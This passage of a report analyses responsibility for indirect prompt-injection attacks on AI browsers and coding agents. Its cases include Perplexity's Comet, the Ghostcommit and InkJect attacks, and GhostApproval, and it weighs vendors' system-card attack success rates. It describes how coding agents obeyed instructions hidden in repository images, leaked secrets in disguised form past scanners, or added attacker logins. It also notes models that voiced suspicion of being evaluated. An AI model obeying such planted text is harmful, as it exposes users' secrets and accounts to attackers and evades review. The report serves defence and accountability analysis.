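Perplexity nevertheless decided that Comet would accept screenshots and that the assistant would work inside the user's logged-in browser. It also decided how to present the screenshots' contents to the model and which tools the model could use while answering. A model provider can make the model less likely to follow text in pictures, but it does not decide whether a question about a picture needs access to the user's email. Such questions almost never do, and Perplexity could have withheld that access until the user asked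 for something that required it.

The vendor usually chooses the model too. BrowseSafe++ tested seven models on 1,024 tasks and gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each, rewriting the injection after every failure. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something rather than give a false answer, the success rate was 8% against Claude Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5, and between 59% and 91% against the other five models. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model could multiply its users' exposure without changing anything they can see.

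The same paper points to a safeguard that a vendor can build around a rented model. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model also identified the page as an attack when asked in a separate test. A vendor could therefore catch many of these attacks by calling the model a second time to check the page before the assistant acts. This check would also raise false alarms, since leading models flagged between 4% and 28% of clean pages.

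The model provider is still partly responsible, because it sells a product with a known weakness and knows that customers build browsers on it. Its share of the blame is easier to judge when the browser vendor names the model, but Perplexity's customers could not readily find out which model Comet used. The AI Agent Index found no outside testing of Comet either. Trail of Bits had audited Comet in April 2025 but did not publish the audit until February 2026, so businesses choosing a browser in between could not read it.

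### A weakness of the whole category

Brave called prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Brave had a commercial interest in finding fault with competitors, and Chaikin and Sahib disclose that they examined Comet while Brave was developing its own assistant to browse for users. However, Opera reproduced the attack on its browser, and Brave's claim applies to its own future product as much as to Comet.

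People who don't sell browsers have reached the same view. Writing about Comet in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. Trail of Bits wrote that the flaws it found in Comet were not unique to that browser. Anthropic, which makes its own browser agent, says on its page about its defences that it regards such attacks as one of the most significant security challenges for these products. In June 2026 the security company LayerX used a text attack to extract data from all six AI browser tools it tested. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

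If nobody can build an assistant that always ignores planted instructions, it is unfair to single out Perplexity merely because its assistant followed some. That does not excuse connecting such an assistant to private accounts. A vendor that knows its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions has more reason to restrict what the model can access, and Perplexity had known this since April 2025.

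The University of Washington researchers studied seven AI browsers and found that four, including Comet, weakened the separation between websites. They carried out an attack on only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky, but it could also do the least. Microsoft, which also makes a browser, partly funded the study through gifts.

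Brave's own recommendations depend on this kind of restriction. It wants browsers to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, and to open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. This suggests that they were practical, though evidently not sufficient.

Competition between vendors is a reason for common rules, but a weak reason for leaving the loss with a user who could not see the hidden text. Perplexity could argue that people want an assistant with access to their accounts, and that a vendor which restrains itself alone will lose customers to one that doesn't. Franziska Roesner, one of the Washington researchers, agrees that competition is pushing companies to release these browsers. But Perplexity weakened its own position further by telling businesses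 that the security they demand was "already built into the core of Comet", as Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reported.

### Advice to employers and the products in 2026

The research firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for now. Its analysts objected that the default settings "prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* sets out what Gartner recommends for an employer that wants to try one anyway:

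- review the security of the cloud service behind the browser, and block the browser if the service fails
- choose users who understand AI well, and give them only low-risk tasks without sensitive data
- keep sensitive material out of open tabs while the assistant is working
- watch what the assistant does, and stop it if it behaves oddly

Nobody can see the faint text, but watching the assistant is still worthwhile because users can notice when it does something wrong, such as opening an account page to answer a question about a picture.

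Employers have another reason for caution because the assistant acts under the employee's login. In its assessment of Comet for organisations, United Nations University warns that other systems and auditors will treat the assistant's actions as the employee's. If the clerk in the invoice case had asked such a browser about a screenshot of a supplier's website, and the browser had then emailed the company's bank details to a thief, the records would show that the clerk sent them.

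By mid-2026 standalone AI browsers were losing ground. OpenAI planned to close Atlas on 9 August, nine months after launching it, and move its functions into another app that people can use without changing browsers, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026). An employer that blocks AI browsers by name will therefore leave some of the same functions available in other apps.

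Clubic described Comet as losing momentum too, but Perplexity has kept it going and extended it to Android and iOS. Users have also filed a class action against the company in California over privacy rather than prompt injection. According to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, they allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history.

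## Ghostcommit and InkJect: images in code repositories (July 2026)

On 11 July 2026 Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, published Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents, which write and edit software for a developer. They placed instructions in an image and added the image to a software project. Agents that later worked on the project followed the instructions and exposed its secrets, the passwords and access keys that let the software use databases and cloud services.

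The Comet user had asked about the page that carried the attack, but a victim of Ghostcommit asks the agent for something unrelated and may never learn that the image exists. Someone must first accept the image into the project, often with the help of an automated reviewer, so the company that sells the reviewer might also have prevented the loss.

### Who looked at the image

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository. Anyone who wants to change it submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the project. Many public projects accept pull requests from strangers. AI tools such as CodeRabbit and Bugbot, which is made by the company behind the coding tool Cursor, now do some of the reviewing.

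The researchers first put the malicious instruction in a pull request as ordinary text. Both AI reviewers caught it and rated it high severity, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. The researchers then moved the instruction into an image. The text now contained only a harmless-looking project rule that referred agents to the image, and both reviewers let the pull request through.

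Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub* reports that the image passed even when it included the words "malicious prompt injection" in plain lettering. Anyone who opened it could have read the attack, whereas the pictures in the Google and Comet cases would have fooled a careful person.

| Who or what did the checking | What it examined | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Usually the code and text of the pull request | The image, which few reviewers open |
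| CodeRabbit | The text; its default settings excluded PNG images, a common format | The image |
| Bugbot | The text, in which it found nothing wrong | The image |
| Coding agent, at a later date | The project rule and the image | In several tools, that the instruction was malicious |
| Secret scanner, which looks for passwords in code | The code the agent wrote | The secrets, which the agent had written in an altered form |

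The developer is the last person who could notice the attack, and sees the requested feature and some extra material that looks routine. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can recover the secrets from it. This version of the attack is less of a risk to a company that keeps its repositories private, because the attacker must be able to read the finished code.

CodeRabbit chose to exclude images by default, and customers who accepted the default settings had probably never thought about it. Google could say that its own default protected users until someone changed it, but CodeRabbit's default itself left images unreviewed. Excluding images makes sense for a tool that looks for programming errors, since icons and screenshots seldom contain any. It became dangerous once coding agents started reading images and acting on them, and CodeRabbit, as a seller of code review, was in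 a better position to notice this than most of its customers.

A customer who removed the exclusion might not have closed the gap. Review tools built for text treat an image as an opaque block of data, as Cyber Security News explains, so the tool may have been unable to read the picture. In its *AI Security Incident Case*, the security company NSFOCUS blames the tools' designers for leaving images out of the review, not the models' abilities. That seems right, since the agents read the same image without difficulty.

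Projects that accept changes carelessly also bear some of the responsibility. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 90 days of activity in 300 busy public repositories. Of the accepted pull requests, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. That figure may include many changes by trusted project members, who probably face less scrutiny, so it isn't the chance that a stranger's pull request would get through. It still suggests that a better automated reviewer would protect only the projects that use one and act on its findings.

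The equivalent in the invoice case would be a screening service that checks the supplier's covering email but not the attached scan. The manufacturer could fairly complain that it had paid for screening. The service could answer that it never promised to check attachments, and the dispute would then depend on how clearly it had told customers that it didn't check them.

### The same model in different harnesses

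The researchers tested eleven pairings of a coding tool with a model. The tools were Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code, each of which provides the harness around the model. Cyber Security News gives these results:

| Harness | Models that exposed the secrets | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Composer-2 | None reported |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus, in a run where it wrote out the secrets and then deleted them |
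| Claude Code | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Sonnet provides the most useful comparison because it ran in all three harnesses. In Cursor and Antigravity, it read the image and followed its instructions. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, Sonnet read the same project rule but refused, stating that sending out secrets would be inappropriate. The researchers concluded that the harness affected the outcome more than the model did.

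A harness can have this effect because it selects the project files the model receives, presents them as rules or as reference material, and adds standing instructions. The same image can therefore look like company policy in one tool and like a trick in another.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on fewer comparisons than eleven pairings might suggest. GPT-5.5 and Composer-2 appear only in Cursor's results, and the Gemini models only in Antigravity's, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved in Claude Code. Cursor's results support the conclusion, because Cursor leaked secrets with models from different companies and changing the model made no difference. But Opus deleted the secrets in the same harness where Sonnet exposed them, which suggests that the model still matters.

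The three results for Claude Code also differ in kind. Sonnet considered the request and refused it. Opus never engaged with the project rule in that harness, according to Cyber Security News. An agent that doesn't engage with the rule is safe from this attack, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to a slightly different rule that it did engage with.

These results make it harder for application vendors such as Cursor and Google to blame a leak on the model and argue that only its provider could retrain it. If they blamed Sonnet, a customer could reply that the same model refused in another company's tool. They also have less room to blame a supplier for some of the other leaks, because Composer-2 is Cursor's own model and the Gemini models are Google's.

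Anthropic also bears some responsibility, because it sells Sonnet to other companies for use in their tools. If the model resists an attack mainly when it runs inside Anthropic's own product, those companies get less protection than Anthropic's test results might lead them to expect. They could reasonably ask what Claude Code does differently. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because switching tools changes the standing instructions, file handling and permissions all at once. Anthropic may also have trained its models to work especially well with its own harness.

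To find the cause, someone would have to change these parts one at a time while keeping the model and the image the same. Until someone does, vendors won't know how to match Claude Code's result, even though they know it is possible.

### How much a refusal proves

Claude Code's refusals do not show that it is secure, because an agent that sometimes falls for an attack can still pass a short test. Suppose an agent falls for a particular attack with probability p each time, and a tester tries that attack ten times. If the runs are independent, the chance that the agent refuses every time is:

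chance of ten refusals = (1 − p)¹⁰

An agent that falls for the attack 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of refusing it in all ten trials, so ten refusals would not be surprising. Even an agent that failed 26% of the time would refuse all ten times in about one experiment in twenty. To rule out a 10% failure rate with similar confidence, the tester would need about 30 refusals in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the attack never changes. A real attacker would reword the instructions after each refusal, as Chen and colleagues did in their automated search. The Ghostcommit experiment recorded how each tool responded to one attack, so its results are useful for comparing tools but provide little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who keeps adapting.

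Claude Code has failed other tests. *Exploit Brief*, from the research organisation AI Now Institute, describes text injections in a software library that led Claude Code to run an attacker's code. Sonnet 4.6 was among the models affected.

Claude Code was also one of six coding tools with a flaw that the security company Wiz published in July under the name GhostApproval. A malicious project could make the agent ask for permission to edit a harmless-looking file when the edit would change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), Claude Code had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the approval box showed only the harmless one.

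Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the project folder and had then approved the edit. It added that Claude Code had warned about such files since early February, before Wiz's private report. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the same problem in their tools as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic, whose tool did best against Ghostcommit, was the only vendor to dispute GhostApproval, and two of the vendors that fixed it had tools that leaked secrets in the Ghostcommit tests. Ranking the tools by one result would give a different order from ranking them by the other.

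Anthropic's argument has a weakness, because a person who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to an edit to another. Approval based on a preview that shows the wrong picture has the same problem. The warning improves Anthropic's position for current versions if it identifies the real file clearly enough for a busy developer to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports Wiz's view that the industry has not settled whether a coding tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgement.

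### A reviewer that opens the pictures

Chattopadhyay and Ediga also built a detector, an app for the code-hosting site GitHub that examines both the text and the images in a pull request. It looks for invisible characters and suspicious patterns in code, and uses a language model to read the project rules and the images. In a test on 80 pull requests it had not processed before, it caught 49 of 50 attacks, including every one that used an image, and raised no false alarms on the 30 harmless changes. In an earlier test, it caught all fifteen classes of attack.

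The app runs a small open model, Gemma 4, on a single modest graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, so it is hard for a company selling code review to argue that checking images is impractical. A commercial service handles far more pull requests than a university test, and each image would add to its costs, but it could check only the images that a project's rules tell agents to read.

But the test was small. The detector raised no false alarms on 30 harmless changes, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, a project that receives 200 harmless pull requests a month would have to look into about 20 false alarms, and people who see that many soon stop taking them seriously. The detector missed one of 50 attacks, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. The researchers had designed it with attacks like these in mind, so an attacker who studies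 it may do better, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence.

The group released the example attack as open source so that defenders could examine it, and Rankiteo reports that the group had disclosed the attack to the affected vendors. Anyone can now use the example to check whether their own tool leaks, including people who plan to attack others.

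The detector is also a language model that reads images from strangers, so an image could contain instructions for it as well as for the coding agent. Fooling the detector would do less damage than fooling the agent, provided that the app can only approve or flag a change and has no access to the project's secrets. Those are sensible restrictions for a model that someone may fool.

Checking pull requests also covers only one route into the agent. In August the same group published GhostSplice, an attack in which a malicious tool server splits its request into fragments, for instance between a tool's description and its result, and the agent combines them. The fragments need not appear in a pull request, where a reviewer could see them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group demonstrated the attack in isolated projects with fake credentials.

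The researchers therefore recommend a second safeguard: monitoring the agent while it works and flagging any attempt to open a file of secrets without an evident need. In their example, the developer had asked for routine code that did not require the project's passwords. A monitor could detect that mismatch without interpreting the image. Malwarebytes gives similar advice and adds that companies should restrict the agent's access to secrets. The vendor can build in these limits, but the deployer decides where to store its passwords.

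### What the vendors did

The researchers told the makers of the affected tools before publishing, according to a Russian-language news report, *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (Antipov, 2026). Neither Antipov nor Rankiteo names the companies notified or quotes a reply. As of early December 2026, CodeRabbit, Cursor and Google appear to have made no public statement about Ghostcommit, and no one appears to have announced that CodeRabbit has changed its default or that Bugbot now reads images. Vendors update these tools often, so any of them may have made changes without announcing them. To find out, a customer has to ask the vendor or run the published example.

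Ghostcommit exploits a blind spot in the way teams review changes rather than a specific flaw with a CVE, according to NSFOCUS. The reviewer worked as its makers had configured it, the agent read a project rule as intended, and the scanner looked for the patterns it was supposed to find, but the combination led to the loss. This is a fair reason not to assign a CVE, but the lack of one has a practical drawback, because many companies decide what to fix by checking their software against the CVE catalogue. GhostApproval, by contrast, received separate entries for Cursor and Amazon's tool, with version numbers that customers could use to check whether they were safe.

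Cursor explained its general position in a dispute over another flaw, reported by the security company Mindgard. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor said the report fell outside both its bug bounty and its definition of a security issue, because it works under a shared-responsibility model in which customers assess the risk of each repository. Cursor acknowledged that it should have told Mindgard of this decision directly.

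That argument is strongest when a developer downloads an unknown project and runs an agent in it. It fits Ghostcommit badly because the repository belongs to the developer's own team, which had good reason to trust it until somebody accepted a malicious pull request. A team that used Bugbot to review the change would have received a clean result from the same company whose coding tool later exposed the secrets. Cursor can expect customers to check what enters their repositories, but its case is weaker when they relied on Cursor's own product to do that.

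Customers also bear some responsibility. A project can require a named person to approve any change to the rules its agents follow, and that person can open any images the rules mention. This would take little work because such changes are rare compared with ordinary code changes. A team that lets strangers rewrite its agents' instructions without anyone reading them has neglected an easy precaution, whichever tools it bought.

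### InkJect and its missing figures

On 1 July, ten days before Ghostcommit, the Israeli security company DeepKeep announced a similar attack called InkJect. Here too, the attacker leaves an image in a public repository, and a model reads it while carrying out a developer's request. In DeepKeep's (2026) example, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator's account that gave the attacker full access.

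DeepKeep lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible. It states that success rates "varied across models" but gives neither the rates nor the number of attempts. This description would fit an attack that worked once in fifty tries or one that worked almost every time, and a company deciding whether to suspend a tool would want to know which.

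The announcement also leaves out the harness, the software that fetches files for the model. DeepKeep says the model retrieves the image from the repository, but a model can't do that without a harness. In the Ghostcommit experiment, Sonnet 4.6, which is also on DeepKeep's list, exposed secrets in one company's tool but refused in another's. A business that uses Sonnet 4.6 therefore cannot tell from DeepKeep's list whether its own set-up is at risk.

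Yossi Altevet, DeepKeep's chief technology officer, says the company manipulated models that would have refused the same attack in text. This is plausible, since training against typed injections may not fully carry over to images. But Chen and colleagues found that plainly worded instructions in documents seldom worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the effect probably depends on the model, the wording and the task. Nobody can reconcile the two findings without DeepKeep's test conditions.

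DeepKeep is also wrong to say that this kind of attack had received little more than a single academic paper. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues had already tested written instructions in images on a range of open and commercial models in March 2025, in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. *Adaptive Typographic Image Injection*, from the security-testing company Promptfoo, catalogues another method, AgentTypo, and covers attacks on agents through screenshots and product photos. The hospital study by Clusmann and colleagues also came out in 2025.

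The error matters for responsibility as well as for academic credit. By July 2026, researchers had been publishing closely related attacks for more than a year, so OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of coding tools could not say that they had no chance to prepare. They could have said so if the attack had been new.

DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in Altevet's conclusion that businesses need "purpose-built security that operates at every layer". Its demonstration could still be valid. Brave had a similar interest, and Opera reproduced one of Brave's attacks. The ASSET group released its example so that others could repeat it, but DeepKeep's announcement includes no comparable way to check the result. It also includes no evidence that DeepKeep's product would have stopped the attack.

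Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) repeats most of DeepKeep's text nearly word for word, including the statement that DeepKeep had disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives no date for the disclosure and no response from either company. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have replied publicly, and DeepKeep does not appear to have released a fuller report with figures. The providers' silence is hard to interpret, because a provider that regards prompt injection as a known weakness may see no reason to respond to each new example.

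A deployer can reasonably conclude that images in repositories deserve as much suspicion as text, and the Ghostcommit results independently support this. The deployer can test its own coding tool with a harmless instruction in an image, and ask DeepKeep for the success rates, the harness and the approval settings before paying for anything. The announcement is not a good reason to switch from one named model to another, or to assume that an unlisted model is safe.

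The deployer also bears more responsibility in InkJect's example than DeepKeep suggests. The login system was ordinary code that anyone reviewing the change could read, so the developer did have a sign that the model had done something extra, although DeepKeep stresses that there was none. A developer who requests an information page and publishes a login system along with it has a much weaker excuse than the clerk in the invoice case, who examined the scan but could not have found anything wrong.

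## What providers publish about the risk that remains

Some model providers publish the kind of test details that DeepKeep left out, usually in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and risks issued at release. Providers also put warnings in their documentation, pay outside researchers through bug bounties, and sometimes issue security advisories or CVEs. These disclosures matter after a loss because a customer who knew about a danger has a weaker complaint than one who had no way to learn of it.

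Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have solved the problem. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that any agent able to read private data and act for a user is exposed. Customers also need to know at least how often attacks succeed and under what conditions.

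### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since replaced its model with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's September figures therefore describe the previous version.

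Both companies used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, and it kept about 1,800 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking private data or making a payment. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes helped write the paper, but nobody from Google or Microsoft did.

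| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Safeguards during that test | General blocking filters on, injection-specific protections off | On |
| Other attackers | An automated attacker for coding and computer use; a fixed set of attacks for browsing | GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker |
| Rates with and without injection safeguards | Yes, for coding, computer use and browsing | Not in the section on prompt injection |
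| Separate rate for attacks in images | No | Not in the section on prompt injection |

Anthropic led even though it had switched off its protections against this kind of attack and OpenAI had left its own on. OpenAI's customers cannot tell how much of the 8.5% figure depends on the model and how much on the safeguards around it. An application vendor that builds its own product on the model needs to know this, because the vendor may not get the same safeguards.

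The lack of a success rate for image attacks is a bigger gap for the software firm in the invoice case. Anthropic's browser test includes attacks that the model sees in screenshots and others that it reads as page text, but Anthropic reports one rate for both. The closest available figure is the benchmark result for computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical screen. Within 15 attempts, 4.1% of those attacks succeeded on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Agents of this kind usually work from screenshots, so the result is a reason for caution about images, though Anthropic doesn't attribute the difference to them. The result also may not apply to a scan with faint words in the margin, which is not much like a screen full of ordinary text.

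OpenAI's section on vision tests whether the model responds safely to requests that combine text and images and that it should refuse. The user makes the improper request in those tests, so they don't measure resistance to prompt injection. A buyer could easily mistake a good score for evidence that the model ignores instructions hidden in a supplier's scan.

OpenAI's second measurement comes from GPT-Red, an AI model that it trained to attack other models. The share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21% on Astra. GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In OpenAI's earlier test on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, and a model should do well against an attacker it was trained to resist. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which the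 user tries to get forbidden help, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it mentions no such precaution for prompt injection.

Google's figure in this comparison comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company in its Gray Swan results. Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had extra safeguards on. The result also can't be assumed to hold for Gemini 4. A firm choosing Gemini 4 should find out from Google, by asking if necessary, who the attacker was in its tests, how many attempts the attacker had, which safeguards were on, and whether any of the attacks were in images.

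Microsoft was involved in the events of 2026 mainly as an application vendor, through its subsidiary GitHub. An attack success rate for the model inside GitHub's agent would measure only part of the agent's risk, because the Ghostcommit results varied widely with the harness.

### When another model answers

Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker improves with practice. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. For the browser test, Anthropic developed attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and tried each scenario ten times. "Probes" in the table are programs that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser result with safeguards uses both probes and a filter that blocks dangerous actions, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode.

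| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Most of the coding results for Fable 5.1 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic puts a cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 to stop people using it for hacking, and when the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 also followed no injections in the 2,826 requests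 it answered directly in the test with the stronger attacker.

Those zeros may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to injection, because it never received the requests that the filter diverted. Those probably included many of the most dangerous ones, since an injection that tries to steal passwords looks like hacking. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the filter diverted only 23% of requests, the two models did about equally well. One of 1,653 attacks succeeded against the older model, and four of 5,471 succeeded against Fable 5.1.

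This arrangement matters for responsibility because the customer doesn't control it. A team that picks Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection may get Opus 4.8 when a task starts to look suspicious. Anthropic has a good reason to block hacking, but the block can send an attack to a less resistant model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact, and it deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its newest model look worse.

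The rates may have changed again with Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with it than with Fable 5.1, though Opus 4.8 still answers when a request is blocked. If fewer requests go to Opus 4.8, the September coding rates no longer describe what customers get, even if Fable itself has not changed.

### How to read an attack success rate

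Suppose each hostile image has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, and the result for one image has no bearing on the result for the next. The chance that at least one of n images succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each hostile image has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk depends on how many hostile images arrive, not on the total. A manufacturer that receives 300 honest invoices in a month faces no risk from them, but a thief can send it 100 malicious ones for almost nothing.

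The assumption that the results are independent rarely holds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older figures for Opus 4.5. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

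The shortfall suggests that attacks succeed repeatedly in some set-ups and almost never in others. Anthropic's browser test has the same pattern. Of 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, all in just ten of the 110 scenarios. If the successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios.

If one set-up in ten follows the instructions in a hostile image 10% of the time and the other nine never do, the average rate is still 1%. If each customer receives 100 hostile images, those with the weak set-up will almost certainly suffer at least one hijacking and should expect about ten, while the others suffer none. The average is one hijacking per customer, the same as if every set-up had a 1% rate, so dependence concentrates the loss on fewer customers without reducing the total. Those customers can't tell from a system card that they have the weak set-up.

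Repeating the same image also breaks the assumption, because a model will probably treat an identical copy as it treated the first. A second copy therefore adds little risk if the model ignored the first, but if the first worked, the next probably will too, including at other companies that use the same product. Anthropic makes this point about email, saying that an attacker can send one successful message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

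The simple calculation is too optimistic when an attacker adapts, because the attacker learns from each failure. Against Claude Opus 5, for example, Gray Swan's first coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts without probes and 0.39% with them. After Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the rates against the same model rose to 90.93% without probes and 18.21% with them.

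Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more powerful than real ones because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices. This objection is fair for a company with an unusual internal system but weaker for a popular product, since an attacker can buy the same coding tool or browser and practise on it in private.

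Before relying on a rate, a customer should also check whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The first coding attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios, or 78%. A supplier will prefer to quote the lower figure, but the higher one is more relevant to a customer facing a persistent attacker. Neither figure measures the chance of a real breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same caution about OpenAI's figures.

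No attack in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. The test had 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios. Because successes tend to cluster, it is safer to count scenarios, and zero in 110 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. Anthropic also developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't cover attackers who have practised against auto mode. Opus 5 had a similar perfect score on browser attacks in July, when The Decoder's headline suggested that it might have solved the problem, but the 90.93% result for coding came less than two months later.

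Rates from different dates are hard to compare even for one model. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a Gray Swan rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the companies gave 4.8% and 27.0%. Anthropic explains that it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, so the higher rates don't mean either model got worse.

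Testing may also affect how a model behaves. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what the two models will do in real use.

### Warnings in the documentation

People who compare models read system cards, but someone who installs a finished product is more likely to read its set-up instructions. In those instructions, providers say less about how often attacks succeed and more about what the user must do.

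A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code states that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it" and makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. That division of responsibility made sense when the tool stopped to ask for approval. By September 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a filter blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous. This default weakens the argument that the user should have caught a bad command, because the product no longer relies on the user to review each one. It may still be safer overall than constantly asking for approval.

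Anthropic is much blunter about another tool, Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests for security flaws. Anthropic writes in the tool's instructions that it "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. The company recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on any outside contributor's changes.

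The warning is clear, and a team that ignores it would find it hard to blame Anthropic. But following it removes much of the tool's value, because strangers' pull requests most need a security check. The sample configuration, which appears before the warning on the same page, runs the tool on every pull request. Someone who copies the sample and stops reading therefore installs the tool without the restriction that Anthropic considers necessary.

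OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before some purchases and messages. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without the policy and 4.3% with it. OpenAI says the tests were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not planted instructions. An agent can thus make a wrong payment without an attacker. After a loss like the one in the invoice case, the manufacturer would first have to show that the picture caused it.

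Google's warnings are also uneven. Its advice on trusting servers warns developers that outside tools can be dangerous, but neither that advice nor its page on image resolution mentions that resized images can be dangerous too.

### Comment and Control

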